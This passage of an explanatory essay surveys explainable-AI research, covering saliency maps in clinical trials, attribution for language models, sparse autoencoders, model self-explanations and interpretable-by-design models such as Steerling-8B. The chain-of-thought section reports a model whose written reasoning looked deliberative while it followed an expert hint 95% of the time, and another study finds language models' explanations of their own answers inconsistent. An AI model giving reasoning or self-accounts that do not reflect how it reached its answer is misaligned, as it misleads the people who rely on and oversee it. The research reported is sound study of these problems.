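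Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the six who used similar training pictures. The groups are too small to compare the methods with much confidence, but the results give no sign that familiarity with Grad-CAM makes its maps more useful.

### The favourable trials

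The newest medical studies report more encouraging results, but the evidence is limited. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, 23 of them from 2025. Of the 33 that explicitly measured trust, 24 reported that explanations increased it, and of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported better ones. Most of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

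The count of better decisions also mixes the effect of the explanation with that of the AI's prediction. One study counted as positive had 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans on their own, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the map was added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. When the surgeons changed a decision because of the map, 31% of the changes were wrong.

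*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit, but it tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. This makes p equal to 1 in the formula above, so anything that persuades people to follow the advice improves their decisions. Even a map with no information about the network could improve decisions in this test if people found it convincing.

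Results from real clinics differ. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received an AI's predictions with Grad-CAM maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19, and they didn't change their diagnoses. Another study, at three medical centres, reported a significant improvement in diagnosis. Neither result alone shows what the maps contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison with the same predictions shown without maps.

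*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports a more encouraging result from a study of people without medical training reading radiology reports. In some tasks, participants and the AI both gave wrong answers, but participants corrected theirs after seeing the explanation for the AI's. An explanation can therefore prompt people to reconsider instead of simply agreeing with the AI.

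Only six of the 51 studies in the review explicitly tested whether explanations protect users against wrong AI advice. Two found that they helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, 28 clinicians made less accurate breast cancer diagnoses when they saw tumour maps and other details than when they saw only the AI's basic output. The newer trials provide stronger evidence for using accurate AI advice than for adding a heatmap to it.

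### When explanations have helped

Maps have helped most clearly when people only needed to know which part of the image mattered to the network. If a map highlights the snow around a husky, any reliance on snow is a bad sign, whichever property of the snow the network uses. For the leaves, pointing people to a vein or an edge was apparently enough for them to find the pattern themselves. It also helped that participants saw several examples and had to work out a rule, instead of deciding whether to accept a single answer.

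Showing people the model's mistakes may help as well. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, scores rose significantly after participants saw misclassified examples and counterfactual explanations. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, and six SHAP users said the information about mistakes only confused them more.

Two studies in the review found that explanations protected clinicians from wrong advice, and both had the clinicians compare alternatives. One presented ten clinicians with evidence for and against a diagnosis. The other showed similar past cases to 16 readers, whose accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both studies were small, and comparison can also mislead people. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, similar training pictures helped people reject the label "lorikeet" for a bee-eater, because lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern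 that bee-eaters lack. But when the network confused two nearly identical dog breeds, the training pictures looked just like the dog in question, and people accepted the wrong label more often than they did with no explanation.

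## Do language models and newer tools escape these problems?

Text brings difficulties of its own, and so do the newer tools that researchers now use alongside heatmaps. Text should still be easier to interpret than images, because a highlighted word already has a meaning, while a heatmap over a photograph shows where a network's evidence lies and leaves people to guess what about that place mattered. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most attribution methods can give each token a score.

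### Highlighting words instead of pixels

Unlike a pixel's brightness, a word can't be changed by a small amount. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and a gradient measures how the model's output changes when those numbers change slightly. The changed numbers usually don't correspond to any word. This problem is greater for Integrated Gradients, because its path from a list of zeros to the numbers for a word such as "superb" consists almost entirely of points that don't correspond to any word.

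Deleting words avoids this problem but can produce odd sentences. Removing "not" from "The soup was not good" reverses its meaning, and removing "good" leaves it unfinished. If the output changes, the model may be responding to the missing evidence or to the unnatural wording, much as an image network may react to a grey square placed over part of a picture.

Deleting text can also change a model's output too little. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested attribution methods on biographies. For every method, removing the sentences it picked had a limited effect, because language models can write plausible text from memory. A model may have copied a birthplace from the prompt and still give the same birthplace when that sentence is removed.

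### Every generated word has its own explanation

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer, a language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The model's own words "Le chien est" help predict "noir" by making an adjective likely, while the English word "black" determines which adjective it is. A saliency map for "noir" may highlight "black" or "Le chien est", depending on whether the user lets the model's earlier words receive scores.

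Nguyen measured how much this matters by applying Integrated Gradients to a model's short answers to 120 factual questions. On average, the scores (ignoring their signs) were divided like this:

| Part of the input | Share of the total score |
|---|---|
| The question | 25% |
| The model's own earlier words | 29% |
| General instructions | 10% |
| Formatting markers | 36% |

Much of the last share falls on the contentless marker that opens every input. When Nguyen scored only the prompt and held the model's earlier words fixed, nearly half of the top five prompt tokens changed.

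Suppose a model adds a false claim to its summary of a report, and the map for that claim mostly highlights the summary's own earlier words. The map shows what made each next word predictable once the model had written the earlier ones, but the report may have led the model to write those earlier words. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such a map that the report had nothing to do with the mistake.

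To explain a whole answer, users can add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log p(answer | prompt) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Integrated Gradients is linear, so a prompt word's score for the whole answer is the sum of its scores for each answer token, computed with the earlier tokens held fixed. If a prompt word scores 2 for one token and −2 for another, the scores cancel to 0, even though the word affected both tokens.

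Even for a single token, Integrated Gradients ranks the prompt words differently depending on whether the user explains the token's probability p or its logarithm. A plain gradient gives the same ranking for both, because the two gradients differ only by a factor of 1/p, which is the same for every prompt word. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path on which p changes, so the rankings can differ, and their correlation was only 0.47.

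Completeness can fail too. Nguyen's main model sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, and its choice can switch abruptly along the path. If a function is 0 up to x = 0.5 and 1 after that, its gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 0 although the output rises by 1. In the language model, the typical gap between the summed scores and the change in output was still 47% of that change after 200 steps. Holding the choice of sub-networks fixed reduced the gap to 17%. The scores were still somewhat useful, since deleting tokens in order of score lowered the output faster than deleting them in a random order for 91% of the generated tokens.

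### Attention weights

Language models seem to come with a heatmap built in. At each layer, a part called attention takes a weighted average of information from the tokens so far:

output = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the information from token i, and λᵢ is its attention weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they look like shares of importance.

However, a token with a large weight may contribute little to the output. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 adds 0.5. Different weights can also give the same output. If two tokens both have the value 3, their weighted average is 3 however the weights are divided between them. Real values are long lists of numbers, but both effects can still occur.

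*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) summarises the debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In 2019, Jain and Wallace reported that the weights often correlate weakly with other measures of importance, and that quite different weights can lead to similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation and how researchers test it. Both points seem right. The weights accurately record one step of the calculation, but information also travels along other routes, including connections that bypass attention. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) concludes that attention alone is not a faithful attribution.

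### Tests that reward keeping more words

Some tests of text attributions delete words at random, using each word's score as its probability of being kept, rather than deleting a fixed list of words. A word with a score of 0.9 stays in the text 90% of the time. The attribution does well on sufficiency if the model's output on the thinned-out text is close to its output on the full text.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method can do well on this test simply by giving high scores to everything. Their results for film reviews include a control that assigns scores at random:

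| Method | Words kept on average | Sufficiency (higher is better here) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every established method because they kept about four times as many words as most of them.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the text. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep half of the words on average, and their squares keep about 36%. With this correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both language models tested, and attention did about as well as the gradient methods. On the corresponding comprehensiveness test, random scores still beat at least two of the eight real methods on each model. So the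 correction removes one unfair advantage, but it doesn't show that the methods find the words that matter.

### New methods and the tests they win

Shilpika and colleagues propose a score that avoids odd sentences by averaging over replacements:

score = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with this token unknown) ]

Suppose a response has a probability of 0.8 with the actual token and 0.1 with the only alternative. If the token were hidden, the model would assign a probability of 0.25 to the actual token and 0.75 to the alternative. The denominator is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275, and the score is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. A negative score means that other tokens would have made the response more likely.

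In one case, a small Llama model rambled when a prompt began with "Passage". The model processes this word as two tokens, "Pass" and "age", and "age" had a negative score. According to the calculation, "entence" was a more likely token. The model gave a clear answer when "Passage" was replaced with either "Sentence" or the nonsense word "Passentence".

The researchers compared their score with five other methods on six language models, using infidelity, deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their score was usually the best or close to it. But they used only seven prompts, and the largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their deletion test also replaced words instead of removing them, which may favour their score because it is built on replacements.

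New methods usually win the tests that their inventors choose. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method won all 40 comparisons. Pramanik and colleagues tested their method, HETA, on four language models, using a dataset and a measure they had designed themselves, and it beat nine other methods. They joined a passage from a story to a science passage containing the answer to a question, and rewarded methods for highlighting the science passage. A method can score well on this test by locating the answer even if the model didn't use that passage, which is also the weakness of the pointing game. HETA's reported scores are also puzzling, because they are between 4.25 and 5.10 when the published definition allows a maximum of 1.

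Rankings from different papers don't agree either. A method called ReAgent ranked second of ten in Pramanik and colleagues' comparison, but it was the worst method apart from random scores in Huang and Chan's corrected sufficiency test. Huang and Chan ran it with reduced settings to save computing time, however. Their own method scored best on comprehensiveness but not on sufficiency.

### Which steps of the reasoning matter?

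Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like an explanation that needs no attribution method. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether readers can tell from this reasoning which steps mattered.

They measured a step's importance by having the model finish its reasoning 50 times from the point just before the step and 50 times from just after it:

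importance = P(same final answer after the step) − P(same final answer before it)

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model generated two similar-looking steps about whether it had made an error. One, a vague remark about the problem setup, changed nothing. The other, about the coordinates of a point, raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if it durably changed this probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of steps did so in the main test, which used mathematics problems. They then asked language models of up to 32 billion parameters to rate each step's importance, and scored the ratings on a scale where guessing gets about 0.02. Even a perfect judge would score only about 0.6, because the probability is estimated from 50 attempts. The best model scored about one-ninth of that.

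Training judges specifically for the task helped, but unevenly. They scored 0.28–0.30 on solutions with wrong answers but only 0.065–0.10 on solutions with correct answers. Wrong solutions may be easier partly because the decisive step is often the one that states the answer.

This measure can give a step a score of zero even when the answer logically depends on it. If a model would reliably work out a subtotal anyway, writing it down doesn't change the probability of the final answer. But the judges' task was to predict that change, so a different idea of importance doesn't fully explain their poor results.

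The measure also detects reasoning that doesn't affect the answer. In 100 moral judgement cases, 58% of a small model's responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt included a hint that an expert favoured a particular answer, that share fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. The text still looked like deliberation, although the answer was mostly settled before the reasoning began.

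### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are meant to show what a heatmap leaves out, such as which property of a fox's ears mattered. An autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal activity, x, from a large stock of directions dⱼ:

x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

"Sparse" means that almost all the amounts zⱼ are zero for any given input. Researchers treat each direction as a feature and name it after the texts that activate it, such as legal terms or DNA sequences. The user gets a list of named features instead of a bright area on a saliency map.

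Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether these features are real. They created artificial activity from 3,200 known features and trained four types of autoencoder on it. In the more realistic setting, where some features were much rarer than others, all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity. Three found only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK found nearly all of them.

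They then used real language models and compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values while the rest learned as usual:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How interpretable the features are, rated automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding single features that match known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
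| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This applies the weight-scrambling test to the tool instead of the network. But "random" overstates the case for one version, which kept each direction at a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature it has learned, while two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The results cast more doubt on the tests than on the features, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that current tests can't certify that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

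*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomized the language model instead. In many settings, autoencoders scored about as well on a random model as on a trained one. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, interpretability researchers replied that the result is valid but comes partly from the automatic rating. The commenter wasn't surprised that autoencoders pick up features of the data more than of the model. Text has its own patterns, which survive in a random network's activity just as the outline of a dog survives in some saliency maps.

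Users also need to know which features mattered for a particular output, so they return to attribution. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) calculated scores for 116 autoencoder features, then strengthened or weakened features and observed the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores weakly predicted the size of the effect, with a correlation of about 0.26, and did not predict its direction (−0.05). Similarly, the applicant with an income score of −2 couldn't tell from the sign what a pay rise would do.

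### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph adds steps to the list of features. Suppose a model is asked for the river that runs through the capital of France and answers "Seine". A graph might link "capital" and "France" to a feature for Paris, and link that feature to "Seine". A heatmap over the question can't show the middle step. (*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* uses the same name for graphs that connect only words.)

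To draw such a graph, researchers usually train a replacement model, built from nameable features, to imitate the original. The graph describes the replacement, which could reach "Seine" through Paris while the original has memorised which river goes with France. LIME has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, lists the fidelity of such proxies among the open problems. It also lists features that change with the random seed, a problem familiar from retrained image networks.

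Researchers can check the explanation in the Paris example by replacing the activity for Paris with that for Rome inside the original model. If the explanation is right, the answer should change to "Tiber".

### Asking the model itself

A language model can also explain its own answer in ordinary words, with almost no extra computation. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 whether pairs of records, such as two for Nikon cameras, described the same thing. The models also had to score each field for importance and propose changes that would reverse their answer.

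The scores depended on how the researchers phrased the request. The rank correlation between scores from different prompts was often below 0.5 for Claude and Llama and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. Scores for whole fields often had almost no relationship to the scores for the words in them. When ChatGPT-5 proposed changes to reverse its answer, only about a third of the fields it changed were among those it had scored highest. When asked how they had worked out their scores, the models gave largely inconsistent accounts.

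Methods that change the records and observe the model's answers were significantly more faithful, but they need many calls to the model. As a compromise, the researchers used the model's own explanation to choose which fields to test, which reduced the number of calls by up to a factor of ten. The study covers a single task, and stronger models have appeared since. But explanations that sound right and haven't been checked against the model's behaviour are an old problem.

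### More than one explanation can fit

Suppose part of a network takes two inputs that are always 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. One researcher says it multiplies the inputs, and another says it returns the smaller one. Both descriptions fit every recorded calculation. They differ only for other inputs, such as 0.5 and 0.5, where multiplying gives 0.25 and taking the smaller gives 0.5.

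Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a general problem. As Nguyen summarises their argument, many explanations fit the same record of a network's internal calculations unless researchers specify the question, the kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure a mismatch.

Anyone who only needs to know what the part does with zeros and ones can use either description. The choice matters when someone wants to predict how the part will behave on new kinds of input, and testing it on such an input can settle which description to use.

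### When does an opaque tool give knowledge?

Autoencoders, replacement models and language models are all networks that people can't follow. If understanding each one requires another network, the explanation never seems to end.

But people often gain knowledge from instruments they don't understand. Most people who use a thermometer can't explain why its liquid expands as it does. They trust it because it gives the right readings in melting ice and boiling water, where a faulty one would not. When Galileo showed his telescope to Venetian senators in 1609, they could check it without a theory of lenses by picking out distant ships and waiting for them to come into plain view.

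People can come to trust an opaque explanation tool in the same way, if its output implies something they can check without the tool. The score for "age" implied that another token would suit the response better, and when the researchers changed the prompt, the answer improved. Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the copyright tag to check what the map of the horse suggested. But a feature's name implies nothing about the output until someone predicts what changing the feature will do and then changes it.

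The check must also be one that a bad tool would fail. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees passes any test in a room at 20 degrees. Similarly, a high interpretability rating is weak evidence that an autoencoder works if a partly random one gets nearly the same rating.

Attribution methods also lack the track record of thermometers, which will very probably work tomorrow if they work today. Tomsett and colleagues found that the ranking of attribution methods changed from one photograph to the next, and other researchers found that it depends on the network. Good average performance is therefore not enough for an important decision, and someone should check the particular explanation. Checking a single word in a prompt takes one more run of the model, but checking a chain of 300 reasoning steps with Du and colleagues' method takes about 15,000 continuations.

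Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, are more pessimistic about explaining ordinary models after training, because nothing in training ties the explanation to the model's calculation. A sparse feature may help reconstruct a model's activity without being a unit the model uses, and written reasoning may be plausible but unconnected to the answer. Their company, Guide Labs, builds models designed to be interpretable, so it benefits from this argument. The argument is a reason not to trust such tools by default, but it doesn't rule out checking them case by case.

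Goworek and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on game-playing networks. Nobody can follow how Astra reads a file of weights, but the researchers could still tell a good account from a bad one. They could compare the recovered program's moves with the network's, and Astra's accounts of the new games with the rules, which they knew.

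## Should opaque models be explained or replaced?

If people have to check every explanation of an opaque model before relying on it, they might do better with a model that needs no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) urged people to use such models instead for decisions such as bail, loans and medical treatment. These models usually have a restricted form, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few terms, so that a person can follow the calculation.

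### The case for replacement

An explanation that matched everything a black-box model computes would be the same model in another form, and nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a defendant who receives one explanation can't tell whether hers is one of the wrong ones.

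An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. Reporters at ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model to the output of COMPAS, the commercial tool for estimating the risk of reoffending. They included race as an input and concluded that COMPAS depends on it. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a linear model could attribute an effect to race even if COMPAS used a nonlinear formula containing only those two factors. COMPAS is a trade secret, so outsiders can't inspect the formula to see whether it uses race.

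Cynthia Rudin argues that saliency maps leave out too much. She shows two maps of the same photograph of a husky, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look nearly identical. They show which parts of the photograph the network used, but not why those parts are evidence for a dog rather than a flute. Researchers tend to publish only the map for the correct class, so readers usually don't see this problem.

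Complicated models also leave more room for clerical errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

All this might be a price worth paying if black boxes predicted much better. For tables of data with meaningful columns, Rudin argues that they usually don't. Her main example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

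1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had similar rates of false alarms and missed cases to COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS found it by minimising the following total:

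share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list of rules would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them. It found the best list for these data in under a minute.

### How far the argument reaches

The claim that explanations must be wrong is strongest against explanations that are themselves models, such as a linear model that imitates a network. Many attributions measure something narrower. The gradient for the fire alarm was 1 for the first sensor and 0 for the second, which was exactly right for small changes but didn't show what would happen if the first sensor failed. Such an omission misleads only people who read more into the scores than they measure, although the studies of data scientists and clinicians suggest that this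 happens often.

The similar maps for "husky" and "flute" show a weakness of particular methods, since LIME highlighted different patches for "Labrador" and "electric guitar" in the same photograph. Anyone can check a method by drawing maps for a few wrong classes. If these look like the map for the predicted class, the method is a poor choice for explaining why the network preferred one class to another.

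The evidence that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes is strongest for tabular data, and much of it comes from Rudin's own projects. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted defaults equally well, and one that Rudin helped build won a prize.

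The comparison with COMPAS is less informative about neural networks because experts designed COMPAS without using machine learning. Its documentation suggests that people could follow the formula if the company published it. The three rules show that a court doesn't need to buy a secret formula. The comparison doesn't establish whether they also match the best opaque model, though Rudin cites other studies of reoffending in which standard and interpretable methods did about equally well.

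She also gives a general reason to expect that good interpretable models exist. A limited amount of data usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large, varied collection of models probably includes a simple one. She acknowledges that this is a conjecture. But if many simple models fit equally well, one may reject an applicant because of her income and another may reject her because of her debts. Each model is easy to follow, but the choice between them is somewhat arbitrary. Rudin regards this freedom as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them.

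Nobody can write a short list of rules over pixels or letters that works for photographs or language. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, and proposes networks with an interpretable final stage. One such network compares parts of a bird photograph with typical parts it has learned from training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. Its score for each species is a weighted sum of these similarities, and its accuracy is close to that of the ordinary network it came from. The sum is easy to follow, but a deep network still calculates the similarities, so a user can see that the throat matched but not whether its colour, shape or texture made it match.

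*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* makes the broader opposing argument that simple models can't adequately represent many interesting problems. It cites an argument that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if nobody can understand the model.

Rudin suggests two rules for regulators. One would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The other would only require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The second seems easier to defend, because it doesn't assume in advance whether an interpretable model can match the black box. Someone has to test one, and the comparison shows how much accuracy the black box adds.

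### Simple models can also be misread

Under the list above, anyone with more than three prior offences gets the same prediction, whatever their age or sex. But a reader who follows the list for a man of 40 with five prior offences finds that the first two rules don't apply and the third does, and may wrongly conclude that his age played a part.

*No silver bullet* argues that this is a general problem. Explanations that people read off decision trees and rule lists by hand can include arbitrarily many unnecessary conditions. Its remedy is to have software find a set of conditions that guarantees the prediction but would no longer do so if any condition were dropped. This takes little computation for decision trees and rule lists. Even an interpretable model may need an explanation, but that explanation can be provably correct.

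A correct reason for refusing a loan may still not tell the applicant how to get one. Rudin describes a model that refuses a loan if any one of several combinations of conditions holds, such as a recent late payment together with a high share of accounts in arrears. The lender can fully justify the refusal by showing an applicant just that combination. But if a second combination also applies to her, clearing the arrears won't get her the loan. The suppressor in the parcel example caused a similar misunderstanding, even though the model was a single subtraction.

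### Are rough explanations good enough?

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that post hoc explanations can be useful even though they only approximate a model's reasoning. Human experts often can't report the process that led to their judgement either, yet patients rely on their explanations. Science also makes progress with idealised models that are literally false.

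They argue that doctors mainly need a working understanding of the system, such as being able to predict how its output would change with the input. They cite a study in which explanations improved that ability, and another in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points better at finding lung lesions when the AI's output came with saliency masks. The second comparison isolates the effect of the masks better than most trials do. To limit blind trust, they suggest making doctors commit to their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

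Their evidence counters the claim that approximate explanations can never help, but it doesn't show that they usually do, since other trials have had mixed results. The comparison with human experts also supports both sides, as one of their own examples shows. A manager turns down a proposal and blames the budget, when he is really worried about his own position. The budget may be a good reason, but finding more money won't change his mind. In the same way, if a refusal letter cites a short credit history but the model turned the applicant down for something else, she could wait ten years and be no closer to a loan.

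### A language model built to be explained

Guide Labs is testing whether replacement can work for language with Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters that it described in a paper in August 2026. Julius Adebayo, the paper's last author, led the 2018 sanity checks on saliency maps. Madsen and colleagues choose certain explanations in advance and train a model so that those explanations hold, without trying to make the whole network understandable.

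They set two conditions for a faithful attribution:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict what happens when someone changes the model or its input, to within a stated error.
- **Validity:** the changes are of a kind that the model met in training.

The income score of −2 fails the first condition because it doesn't predict the effect of a small pay rise, and a grey square over a dog's head fails the second.

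Madsen and colleagues changed the training task to meet the validity condition for words. Most language models learn to predict the next word, but Steerling learns to fill in missing ones. During training, the software replaces a random share of the words, from almost none to almost all, with a marker called a mask, and the model has to restore them. After a trillion words of this training, a sentence with a missing word is an ordinary input. If masking "black" changes a translation, the model is therefore responding to the loss of the word and not to an unfamiliar symbol.

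Steerling's standard maps don't make full use of this advantage. They come from Integrated Gradients with the mask as the baseline, so the path runs from the mask's list of numbers to the word's. The model sees only the two ends of this path in training, because a word is either masked or visible, never 40% masked, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as familiar to the model. The scores also need not equal the effect of masking a word, just as Integrated Gradients gave the first fire sensor a score of 2 and occlusion gave it 1. Masking each word in turn would avoid both problems but would require one run per word.

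For concepts, the guarantee is stronger. Just before the output, the model rewrites its internal activity as a sum of three parts: named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. The step from there to the score of each possible word is linear, so the score is a sum too:

score of word y = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

Here kᵢ is how active named concept i is, from 0 to 1, and Kᵢ·W_y is how strongly that concept favours the word y. The second sum covers unnamed concepts in the same way, and the last term is the remainder. If "football" has an activity of 0.6 and favours the word "goal" by 5, it contributes 3 points to the score of "goal". Removing it from the sum lowers the score by exactly 3, so the agreement condition holds without error.

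The names come from a library of 33,732 concepts, which the researchers built before training. They had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped similar tags, and had a language model name each group. Another program then labelled the whole training text so that Steerling could learn which passages involve which concepts. The model also develops three times as many unnamed concepts on its own.

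### What it costs

Steerling trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens, followed by another 150 billion to repair weaknesses in areas such as mathematics and code. Madsen and colleagues compared it with older open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. These are the average benchmark scores:

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
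| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The two columns use different sets of tests, so only scores within the same column can be compared. Before instruction training, which teaches models to answer requests, Steerling scores roughly 10% below the average of the other models. After it, Steerling scores about 25% below their average.

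These figures can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training. To do that, the researchers trained small models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. They conclude that the layer worsens performance by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. The result is encouraging, but the estimates are imprecise. The fitted curve levels off at an error of 1.86 for ordinary next-word models and 1.19 for models with the concept layer, with an uncertainty range of about 0.5 to 1.6 for the second figure. This lower value more likely comes from the layer's effect on the smallest models than from a real advantage in very large ones. The layer makes up about 89% of the adjustable numbers in the smallest models, against 4% in Steerling, and holds them back, which makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is.

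The researchers could have removed the remainder so that every prediction went entirely through concepts. They kept it because removing it hurt performance too much in small trials.

### What stays opaque

The terms of an exact sum can still have misleading labels. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that also carries information about gender. The scores correctly predict the effect of removing the concept, but a reader who sees "sports" won't suspect that gender affected the output. Training discourages this leakage but doesn't rule it out.

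By the researchers' measure, about 88% of the output comes from concepts rather than the remainder. Some of those concepts are unnamed, so the share from named concepts is smaller. The names seem reasonable. Nine people looked at lists of words typical of 100 concepts. In 55% of their responses they said the words formed a recognisable idea, and in 17% they called the words incoherent. In a follow-up with 34 concepts, people rated the library's names slightly above names that other people had written. These studies tested the library, but they did not test whether "sports" inside Steerling stands only for sports.

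The network that computes how active each concept is remains as opaque as any other. A user can learn that "football" added 3 points to "goal", but not how the model identified the passage as being about football. The researchers say they guarantee answers to specified questions, not an understanding of every part.

Their attempts to steer the model show why validity needs training. Since each concept has its own direction in the model's internal activity, adding more of that direction should make the model write about the concept. After the main training run, this worked for many concepts but made the text less fluent. Some less common concepts never became active, however much of their direction the researchers added. The model's training had not included such additions. When the researchers included some in a later stage, ratings out of 2 rose from 1.07 to 1.25 for the presence of the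 concept and from 0.97 to 1.06 for the quality of the text.

Guide Labs has a commercial stake in these results. Even so, its approach has an advantage over sparse autoencoders, because Steerling's concepts are part of the model's calculation. The main remaining uncertainty is what those concepts mean.

### Training ordinary networks to be easier to explain

Developers can also keep a network's usual design but change its training so that standard attributions are more meaningful. This is a middle course between explaining the network as it is and replacing it with a new design.

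For gradients, this means making the network respond more smoothly, which *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* does with adversarial training and blurring. The resulting maps look better to students and change less when someone adds noise to the picture. But on larger photographs, with ten classes, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 96.3% to 70.8%, and adding blurring lowered it further to 66.6%.

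Adversarial training worsened a second measure of steadiness on all three datasets, and the blurring reversed only part of this. The measure compares how much a map changes with how much the network's output changes, since a good map should stay much the same when the output does. Ordinary networks still scored best on it, for both plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. A hospital would therefore give up a great deal of accuracy for maps that are steadier by one measure and less steady by another.

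Training models on inputs with parts removed looks more promising. Developers can fine-tune an existing language model on texts with randomly masked words, a method Madsen and colleagues credit to earlier work, or train an image network on pictures with missing patches. Inputs with gaps then resemble the training data, and the model doesn't need a concept layer or library of names.

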